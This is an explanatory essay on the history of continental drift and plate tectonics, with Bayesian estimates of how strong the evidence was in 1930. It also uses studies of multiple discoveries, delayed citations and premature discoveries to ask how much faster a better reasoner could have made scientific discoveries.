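Continental drift is the slow movement of the continents relative to one another. Geologists now explain it by plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell is made of rigid plates that move a few centimeters a year and carry the continents with them. As with Brownian motion, people suggested the right explanation long before anyone could test it. For most of the 372 years between Ortelius's remark in 1596 and the acceptance of drift in 1968, hardly anyone had evidence for it beyond the shapes of the continents on a map.

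### Three centuries of suggestions

According to the American Physical Society, Ortelius thought that earthquakes and floods had separated the Americas from Europe and Africa. In 1858 the geographer Antonio Snider-Pellegrini proposed that all the continents had once formed a single landmass. Besides the coasts, he cited identical fossil plants in Europe and the United States, but he also invoked Noah's flood. In 1882 the English clergyman Osmond Fisher started from a theory that the Moon had broken away from the Earth. He suggested that it left a hole where the Pacific is, and that the remaining crust cracked into continents as the material beneath it flowed toward the hole.

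In *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener names several more forerunners and says he read them only after working out the main lines of his own theory. One, Mantovani, published maps in 1909 that grouped the southern continents around southern Africa much as Wegener did. Another, the American geologist Frank Taylor, proposed in 1910 that the movement of continents had formed the great mountain chains.

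The idea occurred to so many people because a glance at a map was enough to suggest it, but the matching coastlines were weak evidence. Coasts can match by chance, just as Italy happens to look like a boot. In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, the philosophers Fano and Macchia put the chance of the continents' fit at 0.9 if they had drifted and 0.4 if they had not. By those figures, the fit is little more than one bit of evidence for drift.

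### Wegener's case

Wegener noticed the fit in 1910 and at first dismissed drift as improbable. In the fall of 1911 he came across a survey of fossils on either side of the Atlantic, and within months he was convinced. He presented the theory in Frankfurt on January 6, 1912, after about four months of serious reading in geology. Nearly all his evidence came from other people's publications, so he is a good example of how much a newcomer could learn from existing data.

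Wegener's argument starts from a conflict between two groups of scientists. Paleontologists had concluded that land animals and plants once passed freely between continents that deep oceans now separate, and most of them supposed that the land in between had sunk. But gravity measurements had shown that continents float because their rock is lighter than the rock beneath them, a balance called isostasy, so a continent could not sink to the ocean floor. Wegener reasoned that if the continents had been connected and the connecting land could not have sunk, they must have moved apart.

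Three kinds of evidence supported him:

- **Fossils.** *Mesosaurus*, a reptile about a meter long, turned up only in South America and southern Africa. Wegener relied on a 1907 book by Theodor Arldt that, according to the Geological Society, collected the views of some 20 paleontologists. Most of them thought that the connection between the two continents had lasted until the Cretaceous period, the last age of the dinosaurs.
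- **Rocks.** A belt of folded rock at the southern tip of Africa lines up with one south of Buenos Aires. Wegener compared this to fitting together a torn newspaper by its edges and then checking that the lines of print run across the tear.
- **Climate.** Glaciers left debris and scratched rock in South America, South Africa, India and Australia at about the same time, nearly 300 million years ago. With the continents in their present places, ice would have covered most of the southern hemisphere and part of India, while nobody had found a confirmed deposit of that age in the north. If the continents are moved together, the ice fits into an area around one pole, no larger than the ice sheets of the last ice ages.

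The South African geologist Alexander du Toit then tested the theory. In 1923 he traveled to South America, with American funding, to see whether the rocks there matched those he knew at home, and in 1927 he reported that they did.

### The objections

Wegener proposed two forces that might move continents. One was the pull of the tides, and the other was a slight push toward the equator that the Earth's rotation gives to anything floating higher than its surroundings. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued in 1924 that these were far too weak and that earthquake waves showed the rock beneath the continents to be too stiff. A rough calculation suggests that the forces would have failed even if the rock could flow:

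- A continent 35 kilometers thick presses down with about a billion newtons on each square meter. The push toward the equator is at most about two millionths of that, or 2,000 newtons.
- From the way Scandinavia has risen since its ice melted, Norman Haskell calculated in 1935 that the rock below has a viscosity of around 10²¹ Pa·s.
- If the push drags on a layer 300 kilometers deep, the continent moves at 2,000 × 300,000 ÷ 10²¹, or 6 × 10⁻¹³ meters per second. That is about 0.02 millimeters a year.

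Continents actually move about a thousand times faster than this. Tides could not explain the movement either. The Irish Times' *Joining the dots between continents* mentions a calculation that a tide strong enough to move continents would stop the Earth's rotation in less than a year.

Wegener's own figures weakened his case further. He thought Greenland had separated from Europe during the ice ages, so he expected it to be moving fast. It had actually separated more than 50 million years ago. Expeditions had measured the longitude of Sabine Island, off East Greenland, in 1823, 1870 and 1906. Wegener used their results to calculate a westward drift of about 30 meters a year, over a million times the rate that the forces he proposed could produce.

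The Norwegian Hans Jelstrup measured Greenland's position again in 1932, using radio time signals. As the Manchester Guardian's *Wegener Theory* reported, he found that it had moved 615 meters since 1870, or ten meters a year. After allowing for errors, he still thought at least 250 meters of this was real. It can't have been, because at a few centimeters a year Greenland would have moved only a meter or two. Longitude depends on accurate time, and the Earth's rotation moves the ground at that latitude about 120 meters every second, so a clock error of five seconds would account for the whole shift. The physicist James Trefil notes that the error in the Greenland measurements was larger than the movement they were supposed to show.

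Drift also had rival theories. O'Hara (2018), in *Continental Drift*, explains that geologists of the 1870s commonly took the ocean basins for sunken continents, which made lost land connections easy to believe in. Isostasy was strong evidence against sunken continents, so in 1933 the American geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed narrow land bridges that had risen and later subsided. They had no evidence for these bridges except the fossils they wanted to explain. But the Isthmus of Panama was an existing example of such a bridge, and raising or sinking a narrow strip of land requires a much smaller change in the Earth than moving a continent. The bridges could explain the fossils, but not the glaciers or the belts of rock that match across an ocean.

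Many critics disliked the way Wegener argued. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes the British geologist Philip Lake, who wrote in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". The complaint had some basis. *Geological Tests of the Hypothesis of Continental Drift* contrasts Wegener, who published first and then altered his theory many times, with Charles Darwin, who collected arguments for about 20 years before publishing.

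### Holmes's convection currents

The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a much better driving force in the late 1920s. He argued that radioactive elements heat the Earth's interior, and that hot rock rises, spreads sideways, carrying the continents with it, and sinks where it has cooled. The rock could flow while solid, because a material may be rigid under a sudden shock but soft under a slow push. Pitch, for example, shatters under a hammer but runs if left for years. Earthquake waves show only how rock responds to a shock, so this also answered Jeffreys's objection about stiffness.

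The currents would supply enough force to move continents, even though only part of it would act sideways. Rock 100 °C hotter than its surroundings is lighter by about 0.3%, or 10 kilograms per cubic meter. A layer of it 100 kilometers deep pushes upward with about 10 million newtons per square meter, some 5,000 times the push toward the equator. Every fact in this calculation was available by 1930, though Holmes could not show that the currents existed.

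### Why American geologists said no

The historian Naomi Oreskes says in *Continental Drift* that the usual explanation for the rejection of drift, the lack of a mechanism, is false. Geologists on both sides of the Atlantic discussed several mechanisms, and many who read Holmes thought he had found the cause. They were also dissatisfied with the theories they had. In *Plate tectonics*, Oreskes (2011) quotes Reginald Daly of Harvard complaining in 1921 of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building".

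She blames three commitments that were especially strong in the United States. American geologists believed in the method of multiple working hypotheses, which required them to collect observations and weigh several explanations before favoring one, and Wegener seemed to have started with his answer. They also had a version of isostasy in which mountains stand high because their rock is lighter, not because their crust is thicker. This version had predicted gravity across the United States very well, but it conflicted with drift, which would crumple and thicken the crust. Finally, they used the present to interpret the past, for instance by treating tropical fossils as a sign of tropical latitudes, and drift could make such inferences unreliable.

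Her account explains why drift fared better in Europe, where geologists knew the same physics. But people don't always follow the methods they profess. Rollin Chamberlin, whose father had named the method of multiple working hypotheses, listed 18 objections to drift in 1926. Fano and Macchia cite the philosopher Ronald Giere's view that Chamberlin cared more about defending his father's theory of the Earth's origin than about his father's method. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Continental Drift Was Considered Pseudoscience*, Chamberlin also quoted a colleague who complained that accepting Wegener would mean forgetting 70 years of geology and starting again.

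*American Intransigence (2007)* disputes the common view among historians that the New York symposium of 1926 turned Americans against drift. It points out that Americans had already discussed the theory at length, and argues that the papers against Wegener were too weak to justify rejecting every form of drift.

*The continental drift controversy* (Frankel, 2012) treats the argument over mechanism as one of several smaller controversies within the main one. Frankel argues that opinion stayed divided because each side could raise real difficulties for the other's solutions, and that it shifted only when drift had a solution its opponents could not fault. This fits the later history well, since geologists accepted plate tectonics even though the mechanism was still uncertain in 1968.

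### Rock magnetism

The evidence that reopened the question came from magnetism in rocks. When lava cools, grains of iron minerals in it line up with the Earth's magnetic field and then lock in place. The field is level at the equator and points straight down at the north magnetic pole, and in between its dip follows a simple rule:

tan(dip) = 2 × tan(latitude).

A lava with a dip of 49° therefore formed at a latitude of 30°. If it now lies on the equator, either the land has moved about 3,300 kilometers or the pole has. Geophysicists compared continents to find out which. If only the pole had moved, rocks of the same age on every continent would point to the same ancient pole.

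In the early 1950s two British groups, led by Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn, began measuring such rocks in large numbers. Blackett had built a very sensitive magnetometer to test an unrelated theory about rotating bodies. When that theory failed, he used the instrument on weakly magnetic sandstones. Most geophysicists at first preferred to explain the measurements by a moving pole, but Oreskes reports that by the late 1950s results from India and Australia pointed to moving continents. The second volume of Frankel's history describes how plotting the track of the ancient poles for each continent showed that the continents had shifted roughly as Wegener had proposed.

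Many geologists were still not persuaded. The rocks might have lost their original magnetism and acquired new magnetism later, and the rule assumes that the ancient field had the same simple shape as today's.

### Sonar and the ocean floor

Ships with echo sounders, which time a sound pulse's echo from the bottom, provided the first detailed picture of the ocean floor. In the early 1950s Marie Tharp, who worked with Bruce Heezen at Columbia University's Lamont observatory, plotted soundings across the Atlantic and found a valley along the crest of the mountain range in the middle of the ocean floor. Earthquakes clustered in the same valley. The range turned out to be part of a system that winds through all the oceans. The US Navy kept detailed depth charts secret, so Tharp and Heezen published a drawing of the seafloor as it might look without water.

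Harry Hess of Princeton drew these findings together in 1962. He had run an echo sounder almost continuously while commanding a Navy transport in the Second World War. He proposed that new seafloor forms at the ridges, spreads outward and sinks back into the Earth at the deep trenches. The continents ride on the moving rock rather than plowing through it, so the old objection about the stiffness of the ocean floor no longer applied.

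Hess needed new data to make his case, but his idea was not entirely new. In 1912 Wegener had suggested that the floor of the Atlantic keeps tearing open along the ridge and that hot material rises to fill the gap. He dropped this suggestion from his later work.

### Magnetic stripes

Seafloor spreading predicts a magnetic pattern that would be hard to explain any other way. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, and during those reversals a compass needle would have pointed south. If lava hardens at a ridge and moves away on both sides, the seafloor should have stripes of normal and reversed magnetism parallel to the ridge, in the same order on each side.

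The US survey ship *Pioneer* had already found magnetic stripes in the seafloor off the West Coast, where from 1955 it towed a magnetometer of a type developed to hunt submarines. The Navy kept the survey's depth soundings secret but allowed publication of the magnetic map, which appeared in 1961 and puzzled researchers. Lawrence Morley in Canada worked out the explanation early in 1963, but two journals rejected his paper. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge reached the same explanation independently and published it that September.

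The proposal still needed a clear magnetic profile across a ridge and a timetable of reversals. Researchers built the timetable by using the slow decay of radioactive potassium to date lavas on land. The profile came from the *Eltanin*, a research ship that the US National Science Foundation operated in the far southern Pacific. On its 19th voyage, in 1965, the ship recorded a magnetic pattern that was nearly symmetrical about the ridge. Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published the profile in 1966.

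The seafloor there moves away from the ridge at about 4.5 centimeters a year on each side. The last full reversal happened about 700,000 years ago, as dated at the time, so its boundary should lie 0.045 × 700,000 meters, or about 32 kilometers, from the ridge. The lava dates determine how far away the other boundaries should be. Suppose there were nine dated boundaries. Using one to set the speed leaves eight to test. If each had a one-in-five chance of being close to the right place by luck, eight successes would provide about 19 bits of evidence, or odds of nearly 400,000 to 1.

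The military funded much of this work. Oreskes notes that the Office of Naval Research had supported seafloor studies since the war, and Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* traces some of the magnetic findings to the Navy's interest in the environment of its submarines. Secrecy may have delayed the discovery a little, but without the submarines researchers would probably have collected far less data.

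### The computed fit

Meanwhile, a dispute over whether the coasts of South America and Africa fit together had led to a calculation. Everett and Smith recall in *Genesis of a geophysical icon* that Jeffreys denied there was any fit, while the geophysicist Edward Bullard was impressed by one that Warren Carey had made by eye. Bullard suggested that Jim Everett, then a graduate student, measure the fit.

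*The Fit of the Continents around the Atlantic* (Bullard, Everett and Smith, 1965) matched the continents along their true edges, on the steep underwater slope at a depth of 500 fathoms (about 900 meters), rather than their coastlines, because a small change in sea level can move a coastline a long way. Any movement of a rigid piece over a sphere amounts to a rotation about some point, so the computer only had to find the point and angle that gave the smallest average misfit. For South America and Africa, the angle was 57° and the typical misfit was 88 kilometers, or 1.6% of the distance moved. The pieces around the North Atlantic fitted to within about 30 to 45 kilometers. Joining the northern and southern blocks required moving Spain by hand and left a misfit of about 130 kilometers.

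Bullard and colleagues did not claim to have ruled out chance. They had chosen stretches of coast that already looked promising, and neighboring points on a coast are not independent. They left out the Niger delta, which overlapped by up to 270 kilometers, on the reasonable ground that the river had built it after the split. They wrote that much work remained before anyone could fully accept that the Atlantic had formed this way. *A harbinger of plate tectonics*, a commentary written 50 years later, says they showed it conclusively, but later evidence has made the fit look more decisive than it was.

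### Earthquakes

The last main test came from earthquakes. Faults cut across the ocean ridges, and beyond each fault the ridge resumes some distance to the side. If the faults had pulled an unbroken ridge apart, their two sides would slip in the direction of the offset. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson pointed out that if new seafloor is spreading from both sections, the sides must slip the opposite way.

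Seismologists can tell the direction of slip from whether the first wave to reach each station pushes the ground up or pulls it down, but they need good records from all around the earthquake. Such records became available after the United States began installing identical seismographs in 1961, eventually at about 120 stations around the world, to detect underground nuclear tests and made the recordings available to anyone. In 1967 Lynn Sykes used them to show that the faults slipped as Wilson had predicted. By 1968 Jason Morgan, Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker had described the motions of the whole crust as rotations of rigid plates, the same geometry that Bullard and colleagues had used for the coasts.

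| Ingredient | In print | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching coasts | 1596 | Maps |
| Continents float | 1855, with good measurements by 1910 | Surveying and gravity measurements |
| Reversed magnetism in lava | 1906 | Magnetic measurements |
| Shared fossils, rocks and glacial traces | By 1912 | Fieldwork |
| Convection as a driving force | About 1930 | Reasoning from radioactive heat |
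| Continents disagree about the ancient pole | Late 1950s | New measurements, some with a new magnetometer |
| Spreading seafloor | 1962 | Reasoning from sonar surveys and other data |
| Symmetrical stripes with dated reversals | 1966 | Towed magnetometer and radioactive dating |
| Slip on the ocean faults | 1967 | Worldwide earthquake network |

### What to believe in 1930

Writers disagree about whether geologists should have accepted drift before these data arrived. Trefil says that the scientists of the 1930s and 1940s were right to reject it and that data changed their successors' minds. Pellegrini (2019) questions the story that the theory lacked only evidence. Fano and Macchia go further and calculate that rejecting drift in the 1930s was irrational.

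Each piece of evidence is assigned a ratio, which is how much more likely that evidence was if the continents had drifted than if they had not. Multiplying the ratios shows how far the evidence should have shifted the odds of drift. All the ratios are guesses, including the more cautious ones in the second column below.

| Evidence | Fano and Macchia | More cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient climates | 9 | 8 |
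| Fossils | 9 | 2 |
| Matching rocks | 9 | 3 |
| Matching coasts | 2.25 | 2 |
| No direct evidence of movement, and no proven force | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| American gravity data | 4/9 | 1 |
| All together | 81 | 32 |

In the cautious figures, the fossils have less weight because land bridges could also explain them. The weight of the climate evidence is almost unchanged, since nobody had a good rival explanation for the glaciers. The failure to detect movement should have counted for little, because drift of a few centimeters a year was too slow for anyone to measure. Holmes had also made the missing force less of a problem. The gravity data fitted a thickened crust about as well as they fitted the American model.

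Fano and Macchia start by giving drift a probability of 5% and arrive at 81%. They say that changing the starting figure a little makes little difference, but larger changes make a great deal:

| Probability before the evidence | Odds × 81 | Odds × 32 | Odds × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 78% | 10% |
| 5% | 81% | 63% | 5% |
| 1% | 45% | 24% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 3% | 0.1% |

The last column uses Fano and Macchia's figures but counts climate, fossils and rocks as one piece of evidence instead of three. The ratios then cancel exactly, and the evidence leaves the odds unchanged. Treating the three as one is too harsh, since a land bridge that explains the fossils doesn't explain the glaciers. But they are not fully independent either, because all three came from the same southern continents and Wegener had picked the examples. He made the opposite mistake by counting six matches across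 the Atlantic as independent. He supposed that each gave odds of ten to one, and so arrived at a million to one.

It was defensible to give continental drift a low initial probability. Harry Fielding Reid, a founder of American seismology, pointed out in 1922 that people had often tried to deduce the Earth's features from one grand hypothesis and had always failed. But the main established theory, that the Earth's crust wrinkles as the planet cools and shrinks, was itself untenable. In the Alps alone, 600 to 1,200 kilometers of crust seemed to have been squeezed into 150, far more than shrinkage could explain, and the discovery of radioactive heat had undermined the idea that the Earth was steadily cooling.

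If the starting probability of drift is between 1% and 10%, the cautious ratios put it between about a quarter and three quarters in 1930. Even this may be too high, because the person choosing the ratios knows that drift was later accepted. Hindsight roughly doubled the odds in Fischhoff's experiments. If it has also doubled each of the four favorable ratios, the ratios together should multiply the odds by 2 instead of 32, and a starting probability of 5% rises only to about 10%.

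So Trefil is right that geologists had no duty to accept continental drift in 1930. But Willis, whom O'Hara quotes, was still calling it a "fairytale" in 1944, which the evidence did not justify. Even a 10% chance that continents move would have been worth expensive measurements.

### What a better reasoner could have gained before 1950

A reasoner limited to the libraries of 1930 could have improved the theory considerably. It could have combined Wegener's abandoned remark about the Atlantic ridge with Holmes's currents to arrive at something like Hess's spreading seafloor three decades early. It could also have predicted the magnetic stripes on the seafloor, because researchers had found reversed magnetism in lava by 1906. And it could have measured the fit of the continents accurately, as Boris Choubert did without a computer in a 1935 paper that used the continents' edges and that almost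 everyone ignored.

None of this would have settled the question, since a neat theory and a better fit could have added only a few bits. The reasoner's most useful product would have been a list of measurements:

1. Compare the magnetism of lavas of the same age on several continents.
2. Tow a magnetometer across an ocean ridge.
3. Date rocks from the ocean floor and see whether they get older with distance from the ridge.
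4. Record earthquakes on the ridges from all sides.

It would also have advised against measuring Greenland's longitude again. Jelstrup estimated the error of his observations at about 22 meters. At two centimeters a year, Greenland takes more than 1,000 years to move that far.

Most items on the list required instruments that did not exist in 1930, but the first may not have. In 1926 the Swiss physicist Paul-Louis Mercanton suggested using the magnetism of old rocks to test Wegener's ideas. Lavas are often magnetic enough to measure with the equipment of that time, though dating them would have been difficult. If the work had started then and taken ten years, geologists would have had good evidence for drift by about 1936, or 32 years before they accepted it in 1968.

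A reasoner that could only read would have had to wait much longer. Good grounds for believing in drift were in print by about 1958, when magnetic results from different continents gave different positions for the ancient pole. Missing data therefore account for 46 of the 56 years between Wegener's proposal in 1912 and acceptance in 1968, and better reasoning could have saved at most the other 10.

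## What counts of many discoveries and surveys of scientists show

Mercury's orbit, Brownian motion and continental drift are famous partly because they took so long to explain. They are useful for studying how a delay works, but they can't show how common long delays are. Scientists also solve plenty of puzzles quickly, and lists of delays leave those out. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden saw alpha particles bounce back from thin gold foil, and in 1911 Ernest Rutherford explained it by proposing that the atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus. Jocelyn Bell noticed regular radio pulses from the sky in 1967, and within two years astronomers agreed that they came from a spinning neutron star.

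Suppose scientists have solved 1,000 such puzzles. A writer who wants ten striking examples of puzzles that took more than 50 years to solve could produce the same list whether ten or 500 of them took that long.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because nobody can recognize a discovery as late until someone makes it. In 1900 the matching coasts had been on record for 304 years, but no list of late discoveries would have included them. Some observations now on file may likewise support discoveries that nobody has made yet.

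Researchers have counted how often several people make the same discovery, how long papers go without citations, and how often a new instrument comes before a major discovery. But nobody seems to have compiled a full list of puzzling observations with the date each was explained.

### Simultaneous discovery

Galileo and three other astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, about three years after the telescope appeared. When several people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, something they all needed has probably just become available. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases of independent discovery or invention from histories of science. Ogburn argued that natural ability probably changes little over the centuries, so the timing of inventions must depend mainly on what a culture already knows. He thought that once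 people had boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to build a steamboat.

If this is typical, discoveries usually come soon after their last ingredient becomes available, and contemporaries could seldom have made them much earlier.

The list gives mixed support for "soon". In ten of its 16 astronomy discoveries, all the discoverers have the same year, but in five they are ten years or more apart. The longest of these gaps, between James Bradley and Jean Baptiste Delambre on the motion of light, is 93 years. Some pairings are also doubtful. One matches Nikolai Lobachevsky's geometry of 1840 with Saccheri's book of 1733, which relies on the reading of Saccheri that Jardine criticizes.

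In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) used the term "multiples" for discoveries made independently by more than one scientist. He had analyzed 264 of them in a paper two years earlier. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton held that multiples are the rule, and that a discovery with a single discoverer would have been a multiple if that person had not forestalled the others. Merton's best evidence was that scientists race to publish, as if they expected someone else to make the discovery first. But if single discoveries also count as multiples, no count of discoveries could disprove his claim.

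The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance would produce much the same numbers. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each grabbing at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern when many independent attempts each have a small chance of success. If the average is m hands per apple, the share of apples with k hands is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!, where e is about 2.718. With an average of one hand per apple, the share with exactly two is e⁻¹/2, or about 18.4%.

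| Independent discoverers | Merton's 264 multiples | Price's 1,000 apples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody can count these | 368 |
| 1 | Not part of the study | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The match is good except in the last row. The 11 cases there suggest that some discoveries attract far more attempts than others.

In 1979 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton analyzed a list of 579 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by two or more people. The list fit an average of about 0.8 discoverers per available discovery. He concluded that multiples don't show that discoveries are inevitable. His average implies that nobody makes about 45% of the available discoveries in the period concerned. He also noted that only a fifth of Merton's multiples fell within a single year, while about a third were spread over a decade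 or more.

The 45% is an extrapolation, since the model's first row can't be checked. If chance governs who finds what, the same data suggest that human scientists miss a large share of the discoveries within reach, though multiples had looked like evidence that they make nearly all of them.

With more scientists searching, fewer discoveries would be missed. Doubling the average number of discoverers per potential discovery from one to two cuts the share that everyone misses from 37% to 14%, and raising it to ten cuts the share to about 1 in 22,000. Merton held that a scientific genius is equivalent to a considerable number of less talented scientists. His favorite example was Lord Kelvin, who shared at least 32 discoveries with 30 other people, so it took many of them to duplicate what he did alone. On this view, a much better reasoner would do the work of a very large number of scientists.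 It would still be limited to discoveries that existing observations make possible, and extending that limit would take new observations.

### How often discoveries have a second discoverer

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of multiples also lacks a denominator. It can show that independent discovery happens, but not how often. Clancy collects studies that instead start from a whole population of research projects, papers or patents.

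| What researchers counted | Share with independent discovery |
|---|---|
| Projects of 1,947 academics, surveyed in 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999 to 2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007 to 2011 | 5.6% |
| US patents, decisions from 1998 to 2014 | 0.02% |

The first figure is an estimate. In Warren Hagstrom's survey, 1.2% of respondents said someone had already beaten them to their current project, and Clancy doubles this because the average project is about half finished. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had the best data, because nearly every team that solves a protein's structure deposits it in one database before publishing. The 5.6% figure is probably too high, because the same author may have introduced a term in two papers.

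Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If someone else has a 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. At 2% a year, it is 67%. By this estimate, most ordinary findings would not be made for decades if their discoverers had worked on something else.

Important ideas attract more people, though. Hill and Stein found that structures with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If an idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the probability that it waits more than 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy suspects that the discoveries vulnerable to long delays are those whose importance is clear only afterward, because few people are looking for them. Brownian motion was like this before Gouy's experiments.

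The Cold War was close to an experiment on this question. American and Soviet mathematicians worked for decades with limited contact, and when the barriers came down, each side had results that the other lacked. Clancy cites the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stumped by a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone he could think of in America about it. Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. Mathematicians don't need laboratory data, and people of similar ability had made progress elsewhere, so the Americans were missing ideas. This is better evidence of headroom than any list of multiples, although data were never the obstacle in mathematics.

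All these comparisons are between people of roughly similar ability. Ogburn and Thomas list three people who worked out a non-Euclidean geometry between about 1826 and 1840. None of them needed a new observation, and mathematicians had been worrying about Euclid's axiom of parallel lines for some 2,000 years. The cluster shows that the problem had become easier for people with nineteenth-century training, but not that a much better reasoner would have needed that training. With sunspots, by contrast, anyone would have had to wait for a good look at the Sun, since only the largest spots are visible without a telescope. The two clusters look alike in a count, so we can distinguish them only by tracing what each discovery required.

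Merton partly recognized the problem. He wrote that historians know who succeeded but seldom know how many others tried and failed, so nobody can tell how many scientists, and of what competence, it takes to make a discovery likely.

### Papers that nobody cited

Some discoveries go unnoticed for years after publication. In 2004 Anthony van Raan, who studies citation statistics, named such papers "Sleeping Beauties" and made the first large count of them. He found that they quickly become rarer as the criteria get stricter. For example, doubling the length of the sleep divides the number of cases by about six and a half.

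*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found 989,205 physics papers between 1980 and 2013 that went five years without a citation. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, then averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which covers 7.2 million medical papers and uses different thresholds, puts the chance of delayed recognition at about one in 1,000 for papers with few or no early citations.

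Qing Ke and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on such thresholds. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) they scored 22 million papers with a "beauty coefficient". It compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its best year. For each year, the shortfall below the line is divided by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), and the coefficient is the sum. Here is an invented paper whose best year is its fifth:

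| Years since publication | Citations | Height of the line | Shortfall ÷ citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The coefficient is 19. A paper whose citations grew steadily from 0 to 20 would score zero. A paper with no citations for 49 years and 100 in its fiftieth would score 2,450, in the range of the 15 highest scores that Ke and colleagues found. The scores form a continuum, with no natural gap between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers. As *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out, users must therefore still choose their own cut-off.

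However, late citation does not necessarily mean late discovery. One of the highest-scoring papers is a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide. Its citations took off after 2004, when physicists isolated graphene, a single layer of graphite, and needed a way to produce it in quantity. It was cited little before then because chemists had little use for the recipe, not because they had overlooked an explanation. Another is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Physicists argued about it from the year it appeared, but citations surged only in the 1990s, when researchers began to use the effect it describes to process information.

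Citation counts can mislead in other ways too. Scientists stop citing results that have reached the textbooks, and the number of papers published each year has grown enormously, so an old paper can gain citations merely because there are more authors to cite it. The low rates are also hard to interpret. Most uncited papers probably deserve to be ignored, so one in 19,000 is a poor measure of how often scientists overlook a good idea. A better measure would start with good ideas and count how many went unnoticed, including those that were never recognized later.

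*Delayed Recognition* addresses the question more directly by looking at pairs of papers. When an author cites two papers together, it may be because someone has combined their ideas. The study found 1,196 pairs, mostly in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, that authors did not often cite together until after a long delay. Each pair might be a case in which both ideas were in print long before anyone combined them, though authors also cite papers together for other reasons.

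### Premature discoveries

In 1972 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that some discoveries are neglected because they are premature, meaning that scientists of the time can't connect them to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His main example was the work of Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, who reported in 1944 that DNA can carry hereditary traits from one bacterium to another. Most biologists accepted that genes are made of DNA only after further experiments in 1952. In 1944 many chemists thought that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, and such a molecule would have been unable to store much information.

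Stent thought it was reasonable to set aside a finding that doesn't connect with existing knowledge, because most such findings turn out to be wrong. His argument resembles the case for giving continental drift a low probability in 1930.

Critics disputed his example. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg recalled that Avery's paper had excited him at once and shaped his own research. The paper also led the chemist Erwin Chargaff to measure the proportions of the four units in DNA. By 1950 he had shown that these proportions differ between species, which a monotonous chain could not explain. So at least some readers understood the finding well enough to see what to measure next, and part of the eight-year delay came from collecting missing data. Ernest Hook edited a 2002 book on the debate, *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*.

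Lederberg and the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman proposed the opposite category in 1986. They called a discovery postmature if scientists could have made it earlier with the techniques they had, and would have understood it and seen why it mattered. Their example was Lederberg's own 1946 discovery that bacteria can exchange genes. They argued that a suitable experiment had been possible for decades. Bacteriologists hadn't tried it because they assumed that bacteria only split in two.

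Postmature discoveries are the best candidates for discoveries that could have been made sooner without new instruments. Somebody would still have had to run the experiment, since a reasoner with access only to published work could only have said that it was worth trying. Nobody has counted how many discoveries are postmature, and calling a discovery postmature is open to hindsight bias because the person judging it already knows which experiment would have worked.

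### Ideas and instruments

In *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* (2024) and related work, Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics examined more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that had won Nobel Prizes in science, and the methods behind them. He argues that new methods and tools, such as X-ray techniques, chromatography and better microscopes, set off most major discoveries. If so, missing data would explain much of the delay.

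But Krauss counts statistical and mathematical methods as tools along with instruments, and someone could have invented many of those methods by thought alone. His sample also leans toward experiment, because Nobel committees have usually preferred discoveries with firm experimental support. They gave Einstein his prize for work on the photoelectric effect, not for relativity. A count of successes also can't show whether the new tool was necessary, since researchers tend to use the best equipment they can get, even for work that older equipment could have done.

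An instrument can be invented late because nobody has thought of it. People in Italy were wearing spectacles by about 1290, but the telescope, which at its simplest is two spectacle lenses in a tube, appeared only in 1608. Historians disagree about whether earlier lenses were good enough. If they were, astronomers lacked data because no lens maker had thought of combining them, and a better reasoner could have seen sunspots and the moons of Jupiter much sooner. An instrument can also be available long before anyone explains what it shows. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through his microscope in the 1670s, but doctors did not accept that they cause disease until about two centuries later.

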